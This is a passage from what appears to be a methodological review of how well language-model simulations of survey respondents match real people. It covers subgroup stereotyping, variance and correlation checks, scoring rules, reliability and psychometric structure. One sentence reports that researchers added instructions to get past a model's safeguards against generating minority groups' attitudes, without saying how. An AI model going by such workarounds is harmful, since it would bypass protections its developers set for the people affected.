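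Real simulations often fail to beat this baseline. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models on ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health to crime. The models' answers for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment were less accurate than the survey's average answer. Their answers were worse for disadvantaged groups, meaning people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. An average over all groups would have hidden this pattern, so the analyst should also report the distance for the group with the least accurate simulation.

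The analyst compares the spread of simulated answers within each group, and the gaps between groups, with those in the human data. This shows how the simulation of a group is wrong, which distances don't show.

| | Humans | Simulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, everyone | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gap between party means | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.50 |

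The simulation's pooled spread matches the humans' exactly, but the spread within each party is about a third too small. This is possible because the total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between their means. For the humans this is 1.36 + 0.64 = 2.00, and for the simulation it is 0.56 + 1.44 = 2.00. If a simulation has the right overall spread but its groups are too uniform, the differences between its groups must be too large. A simulation can also make both the members of each group and the groups themselves too similar, but then its pooled answers will have too little spread.

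Chen and colleagues combine both parts into one number. They calculate the share of the total variance that lies between groups, which statisticians call eta squared, and subtract the human share from the simulated one. They call the result the stereotyping index. In the example, party explains 32% of the variance among humans and 72% in the simulation, so the index is 0.40. For questions whose options have no order, they use Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly group and answer are associated that needs no numerical codes. (It is a different measure from the Cramér distance.)

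The index can rise even if the gap between groups is correct. If the simulated parties had the human means of 3.8 and 2.2 but kept the simulation's reduced spread, party would explain 53% of the variance, and the index would be 0.21. The gap and the spread are therefore worth reporting separately, alongside the index.

### Small and intersecting groups

The number of groups rises quickly when an analyst combines traits. Two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups and three party categories make 96 groups, so a survey of 1,000 people has about ten people in each. Small groups affect every check:

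- **Distance within a group:** the sampling floor is higher, so small groups look badly simulated unless the analyst allows for it.
- **Worst group:** with many groups, one will probably look bad by chance. If a perfect simulation exceeds a certain distance one time in 20, at least one of 20 separate groups will exceed it 64% of the time.
- **Spread within a group:** with 25 people from one of the invented parties, the human standard deviation would typically be off by about 13%, so a ratio of 0.9 would mean little.
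- **Gap between groups:** with 25 people in each party, the human gap would typically be off by 0.33 steps. If the true gap is small, dividing by it can produce almost any ratio, even a negative one. The simulated gap minus the human gap is more stable.

Chance also makes the largest gap among several groups too large on average. This matters when one side of the comparison has far fewer people than the other, as the simulated side does in the study by Chen and colleagues. Suppose half the people in each of five segments agree with a statement. A perfect simulation that gave one answer for each of 100 people, 20 per segment, would show a gap of about 0.26 between the highest and lowest segments by chance alone. An analyst can make the human and simulated gaps comparable by calculating the human gap from the same 100 people.

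Simulations can also fail for people with rare combinations of traits, because a model may rely on one trait and ignore the others. Shor and colleagues found that their 18 models depended heavily on a persona's party on every issue they tested, and performed substantially worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. This undermines one of the main arguments for simulated respondents, that they could stand in for people who are hard to survey.

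Suppose 30% of all Republicans but 50% of Black Republicans support a policy. A model that uses only party would estimate 30% support among Black Republicans, which is 20 points too low. If they make up 2% of the sample, this error would change the overall result by only 0.4 points, so it would be hard to notice in the pooled answers.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos, by contrast, found that rare combinations were no harder to simulate after they accounted for the sampling floor. Both results could be right, since they come from different surveys and models. But a claim that models fail for rare groups is convincing only if the analysis separates the models' errors from the noise in the human answers.

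Multilevel regression and poststratification, a statistical method that Shor and colleagues describe as the state of the art for estimating opinion in subgroups, can reduce that noise. It estimates a small group's opinion partly from larger groups that share some of its traits. The estimates are steadier, but they are a questionable human reference because they rest partly on the assumption that Black Republicans resemble other Republicans and other Black people, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

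In a counterfactual swap, the analyst changes one field of a persona, such as region, and keeps the rest the same to see how the model's answer changes. Using such swaps, *Plausible but Not Valid* found that models' answers changed with every demographic field provided, which produced group differences that the human data did not support. A company that used simulated respondents to check a product for bias could mistake these false differences for real ones, or wrongly conclude that the product treats everyone alike.

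Models may also refuse to answer more often for some groups than others. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to get past GPT-5.2's safeguards against generating the attitudes of minority groups. The analyst should compare rates of missing answers by group before computing distances.

### Stereotyped groups and flattened groups

Researchers disagree about whether language models exaggerate the differences between groups or flatten them. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "flatten", which can mean that members of one group become too similar or that different groups do. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* uses it in the first sense when it cites a 2025 study by Wang and others (a different team from the one that built SubjSim), which found less diversity within simulated groups than among real respondents. Simulated groups can have this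 fault and still differ too much from each other, as the two invented parties do.

The strongest evidence of exaggeration comes from Chen and colleagues. In the US data, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in the models. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, and often more. When the models stated percentages, their pooled distributions were close to the human ones, so checking only the pooled results would have missed the problem.

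Those examples are extreme. The median stereotyping index on the US questions ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. Eta squared is too high in small samples because chance makes the averages of small groups differ. With seven groups and 100 people, it averages about 0.06 even if group and answer are unrelated, and the index doesn't correct for this. Much of the median index could therefore be due to the small simulated samples, but the jump from 1.5% to 67% could not.

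The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' findings about decisions. They imagined a team that wants to target the segment most likely to give answers at the high end of the scale. The models exaggerated the gaps between segments two- to fourfold and pointed to the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey, the models showed a gap of at least 0.25 where the human gap was at most 0.10. A perfect simulation of 100 people could also produce some gaps of that size. Choosing the wrong segment matters less when the real segments barely differ, so the researchers also measured how much support the team would lose by following the simulation.

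Pew Research Center found a similar pattern when it tested whether digital twins could reproduce its survey results. In September 2026, Smith reported that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith adds in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. These two faults are related, because a simulation that gives nearly everyone in a group the same answer has too little spread within groups.

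Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the errors on Republicans, because they are one of the largest groups in any US survey. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, has also said that AI estimates stereotype groups and represent Republicans' views less well than Democrats'. Pew has some stake in the question because it interviews only real people, but it published its methodology and prompts with the results.

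Other studies found that models make groups too similar. *Necessary for What?* (2026) varied whose profile a model received, where the profile came from and how many traits it contained. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Both traits are sensitive personal data, so a survey organisation that gives them to a model takes on a privacy risk without getting more accurate comparisons of attitudes. The study proposes that organisations first use questions they have already asked to test which estimates improve when the model receives personal data.

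Ratto found that models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differ most. On some questions they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, which seems to conflict with the finding that models preserve differences in circumstances. On others they exaggerated differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways on the same question.

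The type of model also matters. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank the distances between groups, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Because so many factors affect these distances, an analyst can't rely on a standard correction for stereotyping. Such a correction could make the simulation worse on any question where the model had already made the groups too similar.

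An average over questions can also hide these errors. If a simulation halves the gap between two groups on one question and increases it by half on another, the ratios of the simulated gap to the human gap are 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.00. The analyst should look at the ratio for each question, or average the absolute error in the gap.

### Errors in overall results and in subgroups

Verasight, which sells access to human survey panels, has measured how much larger errors are for subgroups than for the whole population. In its first test, Morris compared several models' answers to political questions with human answers. The average error in the overall results ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points across models. For demographic subgroups, the average error was 8 points, although Morris and Leff later gave it as 10. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*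 (2025) quotes the report's finding that errors were as large as 15 points for disapproval of Trump among Black respondents.

The error reached 30 points in the smallest subgroups, but this is weak evidence about the model because the samples are so small. If half of a large group approves of the president, the share who approve in a sample of ten people has a standard error of 16 points. An error of 30 points is less than two standard errors, so it is not especially unusual. In a sample of 150 people, the standard error is 4 points, and chance would almost never produce an error of 15 points.

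In the test of digital twins by Morris and colleagues, errors partly cancelled across political parties. The overall results were off by an average of 6.6 points, but the error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The weighted average of these three errors is at least 10.4 points, whatever the size of each party, so pooling the parties cancelled at least 3.8 points of error. Sampling noise accounts for part of this, but probably a small part, since it would average only about 2 points in a party with 300 people.

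The twins' answers were too close to an even split within each party. If 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, and a simulation shows 75% and 25%, each party is off by 15 points. If the parties are the same size, the overall result is still right. So errors can cancel whether a simulation understates or exaggerates the differences between groups.

Morris and colleagues had the model state probabilities for each persona, which may have helped pull the results towards an even split. Stating probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested exaggerated group differences even when they stated percentages.

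Accuracy, both overall and for groups, also depends on the subject. In the test by Morris and Leff, the average error was 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, which party affiliation predicts well. The error was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, and 30 on personal experiences of inadequate medical care. Morris and Leff explain that people within the same demographic group differ widely on such questions, so a persona's traits give the model little information about the answer. A simulation that separates the parties well may therefore be little use for comparing patients or employees.

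### When random answers seem to represent a group

Many studies compare a model's answers with those of several groups and conclude that the model represents the closest group best. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that this conclusion can be an artefact. They compared models' answers with responses to the American Community Survey, a large government survey. As Shor and colleagues recount, the models favoured options with particular labels, such as "A". When the researchers randomised the option order to remove this bias, the models' answers became almost uniformly random, regardless of model size.

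A model that answers at random is closest to the group whose answers are most evenly spread, whatever that group believes. The next table compares Party X with an invented Party Z, whose members choose options 1 to 5 in shares of 15%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 15%. It uses the similarity score of Santurkar and colleagues, where 1 means the two distributions are identical.

| Model | Party X | Party Z |
|---|---|---|
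| Answers at random | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Always answers 4 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Neither model uses any information about the parties. The random one seems to represent Party Z, and the one that always answers 4 seems to represent Party X, because most Party X members choose 4 or 5. A researcher could easily mistake either result for political bias in the model.

To rule this out, an analyst can compute the score of a uniform guess for each group and check how much better the model does. To beat that guess for Party Z, a model would have to score above 0.95. Shuffling the answer options also helps, since real opinions should not depend on their order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models that are now old, and many current simulations have the opposite fault of too little variety. But the artefact can still occur when a model's stated percentages are too flat, as with the one that seemed to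 match Mongolia closely in Liu and colleagues' study.

### Corrections that help some groups more than others

Correcting a simulation with human data can make it more accurate overall but less accurate for some groups. Kambhatla and colleagues first tested whether naming a group in the prompt made the model's answers more like that group's. Naming the group raised the average score for stated percentages by only one point out of 100 and did not change the score for repeated sampling.

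Their correction formula helped more. It predicts the human share for an answer option from the share that a model gives it. For example, if data from several questions show that options given 60% by the model usually attract 40% of people, the formula would change 60% to about 40%. The researchers apply the formula to every option, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. The correction raised the score in 94.8% of the combinations of dataset, model and method, and the average improvement across all combinations was 16.3%. As few as one to ten human distributions were enough to fit a useful formula.

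Scores improved for some groups and worsened for others. One likely reason is that each formula applies to all groups in a dataset. Suppose a model predicts 80% support in two groups, while the human figures are 60% and 78%. A formula that fits both as well as possible would change 80% to 69%. The first group's error would fall from 20 points to 9, but the second group's would rise from 2 points to 9. The average error would fall from 11 points to 9, so the overall result would look like an improvement.

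Scores also varied less after the correction in 87.2% of the combinations, so it usually brought very poor results closer to the rest. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on which groups matter to the user. A separate formula for each group would avoid the problem, but it needs human answers from every group, and these are scarcest for the small groups that researchers most want to simulate. Before adopting any correction, an analyst can compare each group's distance with and without it on questions not used to fit it.

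## Checking how answers combine within a respondent

A simulation can match the human response distribution on every question even if none of its simulated respondents answers like a real person. Ten five-point items allow almost 10 million different sets of answers, but 40 shares describe all ten response distributions. Many different populations therefore fit the same 40 shares, as with the two housing questions in the invented town.

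The way an analyst questions the model affects these combinations. Most studies ask each question in a separate call, so the model can't see its earlier answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) points out that this pairs answers at random among respondents with the same persona. A simulated renter who calls rents outrageous is then no more likely to support rent control than other renters with the same persona.

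Answers can also be too closely linked if a model relies heavily on one trait. Suppose two parties are the same size, each of two plans has the support of 80% of one party and 20% of the other, and a person's answers are related only through party. The correlation between support for the two plans is 0.36. If a simulation exaggerates the split to 95% and 5%, the correlation rises to 0.81, even though half of all respondents still support each plan.

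### Correlation matrices

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of questions. The analyst computes one matrix from the human answers and one from the simulated answers, then checks whether the same pairs have high and low correlations in both and how much each pair's correlation differs between them.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used this check to compare two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The first was to instruct the model to answer as such a person. The second was to use OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model trained further on Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. Each version gave 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions.

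The additional training produced more accurate response distributions than persona prompting in eight of the ten groups. The table shows how well each method reproduced the correlations for the 175 questions with ordered options.

| | Similarity of the pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Additional training | 0.090 | 0.638 |
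| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompting reproduced the human pattern slightly better than the other method did, but its errors were larger on average. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting was better on both measures, with a similarity of 0.240 against −0.018 for the other method. Both methods were still far from the human pattern.

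However, these correlations don't describe individuals. Each answer came from a separate prompt, so there were no complete simulated respondents. Williams and colleagues instead correlated the average answers of the ten groups, which shows whether groups with a high average on one question also have a high average on another. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that a score based on these averages stays the same if an analyst shuffles the answers to each question among the members of a group, because the averages don't change. Real survey data shuffled this way would still get a perfect score, even though each respondent's answers would no longer be together. In their test on the World Values Survey, answers drawn independently for each question scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human data. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest generating full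 respondents, whose answers an analyst could correlate directly.

Correlations between answers only compare two questions at a time. Suppose a survey has three statements, and every human agrees with either one or all three, while every simulated respondent agrees with either none or two. If the possible combinations are equally common within each population, half of each population agrees with each statement and every correlation between statements is zero. The two correlation matrices are therefore identical, even though no simulated respondent gives the same set of answers as any human.

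### Energy distance and the variogram score

The energy distance can in principle detect any difference between two joint distributions, but it can be much less sensitive to errors in how answers combine than to errors in the answers to single questions. In the next example, people agree (1) or disagree (0) with two statements.

| | Agree with both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Correlation | Energy distance | Variogram distance |
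|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | – | – |
| Too coherent | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| Unrelated answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Too favourable | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.057 | 0.000 |

The "too coherent" and "unrelated" simulations match both response distributions exactly. The "too favourable" simulation has nearly the right correlation, but 70% of its respondents agree with the first statement instead of 50%. The energy distance is slightly larger for this 20-point error than for raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.80.

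The weakness is more obvious in the energy score, which also includes the entropy that even a perfect simulation has. A perfect simulation would average 0.424 and the "too coherent" one 0.450, only 6% more. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, concluded from computer experiments that the score is poor at detecting wrong dependence between variables. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeated the experiments on a larger scale and found the same pattern, but noted that Pinson and Tastu had considered only relative changes in the score. Subtracting the entropy makes the error easier to see but doesn't remove sampling noise. With 100 people on each side, the sampling floor of the energy distance in this example is 0.017, about three times the distance of the "unrelated" simulation.

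*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) recounts this criticism and another by Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill, that the energy score can't distinguish a good representation of a distribution from a very sparse one. In 2015 Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score, which looks at the gap between a person's answers to two questions:

VS(Q, y) = Σ (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)², summed over pairs of questions

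Here y_i is the person's answer to question i, X_i is a simulated answer, and p is a power such as 0.5 or 1. In the example, 40% of humans give different answers to the two statements, compared with 10% of the "too coherent" respondents. The variogram distance is the square of the gap between these two rates, 0.09. The average score is 0.24 for a perfect simulation and 0.33 for the "too coherent" one, an increase of 38%.

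The variogram score can also miss serious errors. In the "too favourable" simulation, 40% of respondents give different answers to the two statements, as in the real data, so the distance is zero despite the 20-point error. Adding one point to every simulated answer would not change the score. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and an analyst should use it alongside a distance for each question. The questions also need comparable scales, because the score subtracts one answer from another.

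### Simulated publics that are too consistent

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) start from political scientist Philip Converse's classic 1964 argument that most voters form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely hold ideologically consistent views. If Converse was right, someone's opinion on climate policy should reveal little about their opinion on health care for veterans.

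The team tested this with three US surveys: the control group of a study on newspaper opinion pieces (622 people, 14 questions), the 2024 General Social Survey (856 people, 12 questions) and a study of federal spending (1,284 people, five questions). Each model received a real participant's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the opinion-piece study's results as multiples of the human values.

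| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Across all surveys and models, simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as humans' opinions, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Between two human samples, these ratios were at most 1.08 and 1.20. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model, was the least realistic on every measure. The other two models answered each question separately, but GPT-6.1 Sol answered them all in a single call, which may have made its answers more consistent.

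The correlation ratios probably understate the problem. They average the size of each correlation regardless of its sign, so chance correlations don't cancel out. In the opinion-piece study, answers drawn independently for each question scored 0.37, although their true correlation was zero. This noise raises both the human and simulated averages, which pulls their ratio towards 1.

After Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to every question to match the human distribution, unrelated opinions in the opinion-piece study were still more correlated than among humans, by a factor of 1.54 for Qwen and 2.43 for Gemma. Telling the model that real people often hold mixed views reduced the correlations by at most about 15% and made members of the same party even more alike.

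### Energy distance within parties

Bang and colleagues also compared whole sets of answers, using the energy distance from *Energy statistics* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013). They divided each answer by the human standard deviation for that question, computed the distance separately for Democrats and Republicans, and averaged the two so that errors could not cancel between parties. In the opinion-piece study, with the overall distributions already matched, the distance from human answers was 0.252 for Qwen and 0.424 for Gemma, compared with about zero between two human samples.

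Their results on the General Social Survey also show that wrong combinations can have little effect on the energy distance. When the team matched Qwen's answer distributions to the human ones within each party, instead of only overall, the energy distance fell from 0.098 to 0.017. The correlation error, which combines the differences between all the human and simulated correlations, fell only from 1.47 to 1.23, compared with 0.72 between two human samples. Answers drawn independently within each party had a similar energy distance to Qwen's, at 0.022. Yet correlations between unrelated opinions were 1.33 times the human level in Qwen's answers and 0.66 times the human level in the independent ones. The energy distance within parties can therefore be small because the response distributions match, even when the combinations are wrong.

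### Why random answers can improve a correlation score

When a simulation's opinions correlate too strongly, making its answers more random brings the correlations closer to the human ones. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.3 among humans and 0.6 in the simulation. If the analyst adds enough randomness that only half the variance in each answer reflects stable differences between respondents, the simulated correlation falls to 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. This matches the human correlation, but the simulated respondents would often answer differently if asked again.

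Test–retest reliability measures how consistently simulated respondents answer. The analyst asks each simulated respondent the same question twice, independently, and computes the correlation between the two sets of answers. The analyst then divides this correlation by the same correlation among humans. A ratio of 1 means that simulated respondents are as consistent as people.

In the opinion-piece study, most participants answered the same questions again ten days later, which provided a human benchmark for reliability. Qwen's ordinary demographic personas had a correlation error of 1.65, compared with 1.10 between two human samples, but their reliability was only 52% of the human level. When Bang and colleagues raised reliability to 94% of the human level by making each persona's most likely answers even more likely, the correlation error rose to 2.54, so much of the apparent accuracy had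 come from randomness in the answers.

Higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories had the same weakness, with Qwen reaching only 33% to 59% of human reliability. Real people moved from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1% of cases, while these simulated respondents did so in 14.9% to 18.1%. A company that used them to track opinion over time would see apparent changes of opinion when nothing had happened.

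Other models are too consistent. Gemma's personas usually changed sides less often than people did. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 31 models answered a workplace questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 simulated employees. The reliability of their scale scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 models were at or above the published human value of 0.78. High reliability alone is not evidence of realism, since a model that always gives its most likely answer will give the same answers every time. People also sometimes change their opinions between tests, so the human figure is only an approximate target.

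### Giving simulated respondents stable opinions of their own

Bang and colleagues propose a remedy called Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), which replaces random answers with lasting differences between people. Besides demographic traits, each persona receives a level of interest in politics, ratings of how important six values are, and a position on each issue relative to others with similar politics. For example, one strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate policy but much more liberal on banks. The method draws these details at random, without using any individual's survey answers. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party more often.

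The team then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the distributions within each party to match the human ones. For a fair comparison, the next table gives each method's correlation error at 90% of human reliability.

| Survey | Model | LPP | Best other method | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces | Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
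| Federal spending | Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Opinion pieces | Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Federal spending | Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

LPP had the lowest error in every case, although the team had chosen its settings using only Qwen and the opinion-piece study. The advantage is least certain for Gemma on federal spending, where LPP was best in only 76% of repeated samples. LPP's errors are still 1.3 to 2.2 times as large as those between two human samples.

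The stable positions on issues seem to matter most. Replacing the added details with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's correlation error in the opinion-piece study to 2.10. But much of the benefit for Qwen does not depend on how it processes the persona. Shifting the ordinary personas' answer probabilities by a formula, without adding anything to the prompt, gave an error of 1.74. The same formula barely helped Gemma.

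The method also requires the analyst to name each issue in advance. When the team gave personas positions on three issues and asked about two others, opinions on those two were still 1.53 times as correlated with the rest as among humans, close to the 1.55 for ordinary personas. With GPT-6.1 Sol, LPP had an error of 2.47, against 3.91 for ordinary personas, when the team matched only the overall distributions. When the team matched distributions within parties, LPP had an error of 2.22, against 1.91 for a simple instruction to be diverse. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each position to every question on that issue, which made answers within an issue too similar.

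### Distance to the nearest respondent

Kumagae and Kaneko compare respondents directly, treating each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measuring the distance between two people as their average difference per question. For questions with an ordered scale, the difference is the number of steps between the two answers divided by the maximum possible number of steps. For other questions, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ.

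For every human, they find the nearest simulated respondent and take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects people whom the simulation represents poorly. They divide it by the same percentile of the distances from each human to the nearest other human:

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human → nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human)

The off-support ratio reverses the direction of the search:

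off-support ratio = d₉₅(simulated → nearest human) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human)

Both ratios should be about 1 for a new human sample of the same size. A coverage gap above 1 means some people are farther from the closest simulated respondent than they would be from the closest other person. An off-support ratio above 1 means some simulated respondents are unusually far from any real person. If every simulated respondent were a copy of one typical human, the off-support ratio would be zero but the coverage gap would be large.

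The team used the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They defined hundreds of groups by up to eight traits and had each model simulate 100 people per group. The models answered one question at a time, given up to three of the respondent's earlier answers. The table shows the World Values Survey results, including those for three statistical methods that use no language model. A Gaussian copula reproduces each question's distribution and the correlations between pairs of questions. A latent class model mixes two types of respondent, each with its own answer distributions.

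| | Coverage gap | Coverage gap after matching each question | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | – | 1.001 |
| Copula | 1.041 | – | 0.946 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | – | 0.959 |
| Independent answers | 1.158 | – | 0.989 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 0.840 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.013 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 0.994 |
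| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 0.992 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 0.722 |

All six models did worse than drawing every answer independently from the human distributions. Much of this gap came from errors on single questions. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution on each question, all six did slightly better than independent answers, so their combinations of answers contain some real information, though less than the copula's.

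The team fitted the statistical methods to the same people it used for testing, which gave these methods an advantage. When the team fitted them to other people in the larger groups, the copula's gap rose from 1.047 to 1.088, still well below any language model's gap. But the statistical methods, like the lookup table in the study by Chen and colleagues, need human answers to the same questions.

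The low off-support ratios of Llama, Gemma and Gemini show that their simulated respondents clustered around typical people. On the World Values Survey, the three models came closer to humans than independent answers did when measured by the median distance instead of the 95th percentile. They represented typical people fairly well but unusual people badly, so they are a poor choice for finding rare combinations of views.

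The team tried stronger settings on a subset of the groups, where independent answers had a gap of 1.161 and the copula 1.040:

- **All earlier answers in the prompt:** the gap fell for every model. Gemma's fell from 1.205 to 1.113, significantly better than independent answers.
- **More reasoning:** the gap of GPT-5.4 nano fell from 1.270 to 1.213.
- **Larger models:** GPT-5.4 reached 1.199, but its off-support ratio fell from the smaller model's 0.990 to 0.692, so its respondents were more alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly larger gap than Flash-Lite (1.238 against 1.218).
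- **Higher or lower temperature:** the gap changed by at most 0.033.
- **More simulated respondents:** with 10,000 per group instead of 100, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13. By extrapolation, they would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 to reach 1.

No setting beat the copula on either survey. On the election survey, a few settings did better than independent answers, including Llama with all its earlier answers in the prompt (1.156 against 1.266).

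The coverage gap doesn't measure whether each kind of respondent is as common as it should be. If 1% of humans and 30% of simulated respondents share an unusual set of views, each of those humans still has a close counterpart. A simulation that copied real respondents from its training data would also score well. Missing answers can raise the gap slightly because people skip more questions than models do, but all six models still did worse than independent answers after correcting for this.

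### Psychometric structure

Psychologists usually combine several items into a scale that measures one trait, then study how the scales relate to each other. *Plausible but Not Valid* tests whether simulated answers can support this kind of research. It uses a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement and work performance. Thirty-seven models filled in the questionnaire for 100 of these employees, based on 11 facts about each, such as age, role and industry. The audit covers six dimensions:

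- **Distribution:** how closely the answers to each item match the human ones.
- **Correlation:** how similar the two correlation matrices are.
- **Reliability:** whether the items of a scale agree with each other as much as they do among humans, measured by Cronbach's alpha. (This is different from test–retest reliability.)
- **Mediation:** whether attitudes to change are linked to performance through engagement, and how strongly.
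- **Group differences:** whether groups such as managers and other employees differ in the same direction and by a similar amount.
- **Factor structure:** whether the items cluster into the same underlying traits.

The audit combines the first five dimensions into a score from 0 to 1 and reports factor structure separately. The table omits the reliability component, which barely differs between the models.

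| | Combined score | Distribution | Correlation | Mediation | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.707 | 0.672 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.722 | 0.382 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.998 | 0.520 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.809 | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.761 | 0.515 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.957 | 0.336 |
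| Average answer of all 37 models | 0.560 | 0.629 | 0.752 | 0.000 | 0.293 |
| Independent answers | 0.444 | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.667 | 0.395 |

The best language model did about as well as a copula fitted without data from the people it simulated. Averaging all the models' answers did worse than any single model because it removed differences between respondents.

MiniMax M3's first place depends on the mediation component, which is a weak measure. Independent answers, which have no links between scales, score 0.667 on it, and real answers score only 0.707. If this component were dropped and the other weights rescaled, MiniMax M3 would fall to 0.77, behind MiniMax M2.7 at 0.82. The copula would score 0.85 and the real answers 0.93.

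The models' answers were too coherent within the questionnaire. In their answers, 67% of the testable pairs of related subscales were too similar to count as separate traits, compared with 33% among humans. Cronbach's alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of cases. The audit attributes this partly to the narrow range of the models' answers, but shrinking all answers towards the mean by the same factor would leave alpha unchanged. The stronger correlations between items are a better explanation.

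A simulation's factor structure can look more accurate than it is. On the engagement questionnaire, the average similarity between human and simulated factors was 0.86 out of 1, but randomly relabelling the items still gave 0.76. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On the performance questionnaire, by contrast, all 30 models that produced a usable solution beat chance.

The audit also trained a classifier to distinguish simulated respondents from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its median score was 0.99, and it scored 0.97 on the model hardest to detect. The classifier could not distinguish respondents generated by a copula from real ones, but that copula was fitted to the full human sample.

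These errors can lead to false research findings. The audit predicted performance from attitudes and engagement, using one formula fitted to real employees and others fitted to simulated ones. When tested on a separate group of real employees, the formula fitted to real employees explained 28% of the variation in performance. The formulas fitted to simulated employees were on average worse than predicting the same performance for everyone, although those from four models did as well as the human formula. Seven indirect links between scales were not statistically significant among humans, but four of them were significant in the models' pooled answers, so a researcher relying on the simulated data could have published an effect that the human data did not support. The evidence comes from one survey of 263 people, three quarters of them women, in spring 2020. A sample of that size can also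 miss weak effects that are real.

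## What matching answers show about people's values

When a model's answers are close to those of Germans, conservatives or Muslims, researchers often conclude that the model represents that group's values. This follows only if the points chosen on the scale reflect the same attitudes in the simulation as among people, and if those attitudes stay the same when the model answers in its own words. A close match on average must also hold on each topic, and reproducing a group's answers must mean sharing or serving its values. Any of these four conditions can fail even when the distributions, the subgroups and the combinations of answers all match.

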